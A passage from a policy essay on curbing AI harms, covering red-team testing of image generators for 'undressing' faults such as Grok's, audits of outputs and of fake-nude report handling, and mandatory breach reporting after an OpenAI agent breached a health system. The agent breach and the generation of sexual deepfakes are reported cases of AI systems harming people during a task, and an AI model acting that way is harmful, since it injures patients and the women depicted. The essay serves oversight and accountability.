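Testing before release is the most direct remedy for known faults. A developer could have testers upload artificial pictures of clothed adults, as CBS News did, and try to get nudity through every button and wording they can think of. A reporter exposed Grok's fault on her first attempt, so the tests can be simple. Tests miss unfamiliar risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but undressing is a familiar one. Making developers act on the results is harder, since xAI had identified the risk of sexual deepfakes and rated it low. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently, with penalties for companies that refuse. Such tests would do little about vendors that hide from regulators, and strict filters will block some legitimate work, such as swimwear advertisements. The Medicare breach happened during a test, so any rule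 for agents would also have to cover internal use.

A duty to search for harm would make developers look for victims instead of waiting to hear from them. OpenAI's review shows that a company can search a very large number of records. An image company could regularly check a random sample of its outputs, estimate how many show real people undressed, and send the figure to a regulator. This would reduce users' privacy, because staff or software would have to inspect pictures that users made in private. The company would also struggle to warn the women shown without running face recognition on them, so this duty would help more with source fixes than with takedowns.

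Searching helps the victim only if the company passes on what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to report breaches by their agents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new law could copy an existing Australian rule that gives companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the warning forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach or ensured that anyone read the inbox.

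Random audits of reports would check whether platforms help victims who get no publicity. Suppose a platform ignores 20% of valid reports of fake nudes. A random sample of 400 valid reports would contain about 80 ignored ones, and the estimate would usually fall within four percentage points of the true rate. That precision is almost the same whether the platform receives ten thousand reports or ten million, and it doesn't depend on the victims' fame. But a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of missing a fault that affects one report in 10,000, so auditors should take extra samples from the most severe categories.

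Platforms should also publish the share of reported pictures still up 48 hours after the first report, including those whose reports they rejected or allowed to expire. An average removal time can mislead. If a platform removes 60 of 100 reported pictures after one day and never acts on the other 40, it can truthfully announce an average of one day. Wentworth's software executive is a warning here too, because a company judged on the 48-hour share could lower it by hiding the reporting form or making it harder to complete. Regulators could catch that by sending test reports, as the Michigan researchers did on X.
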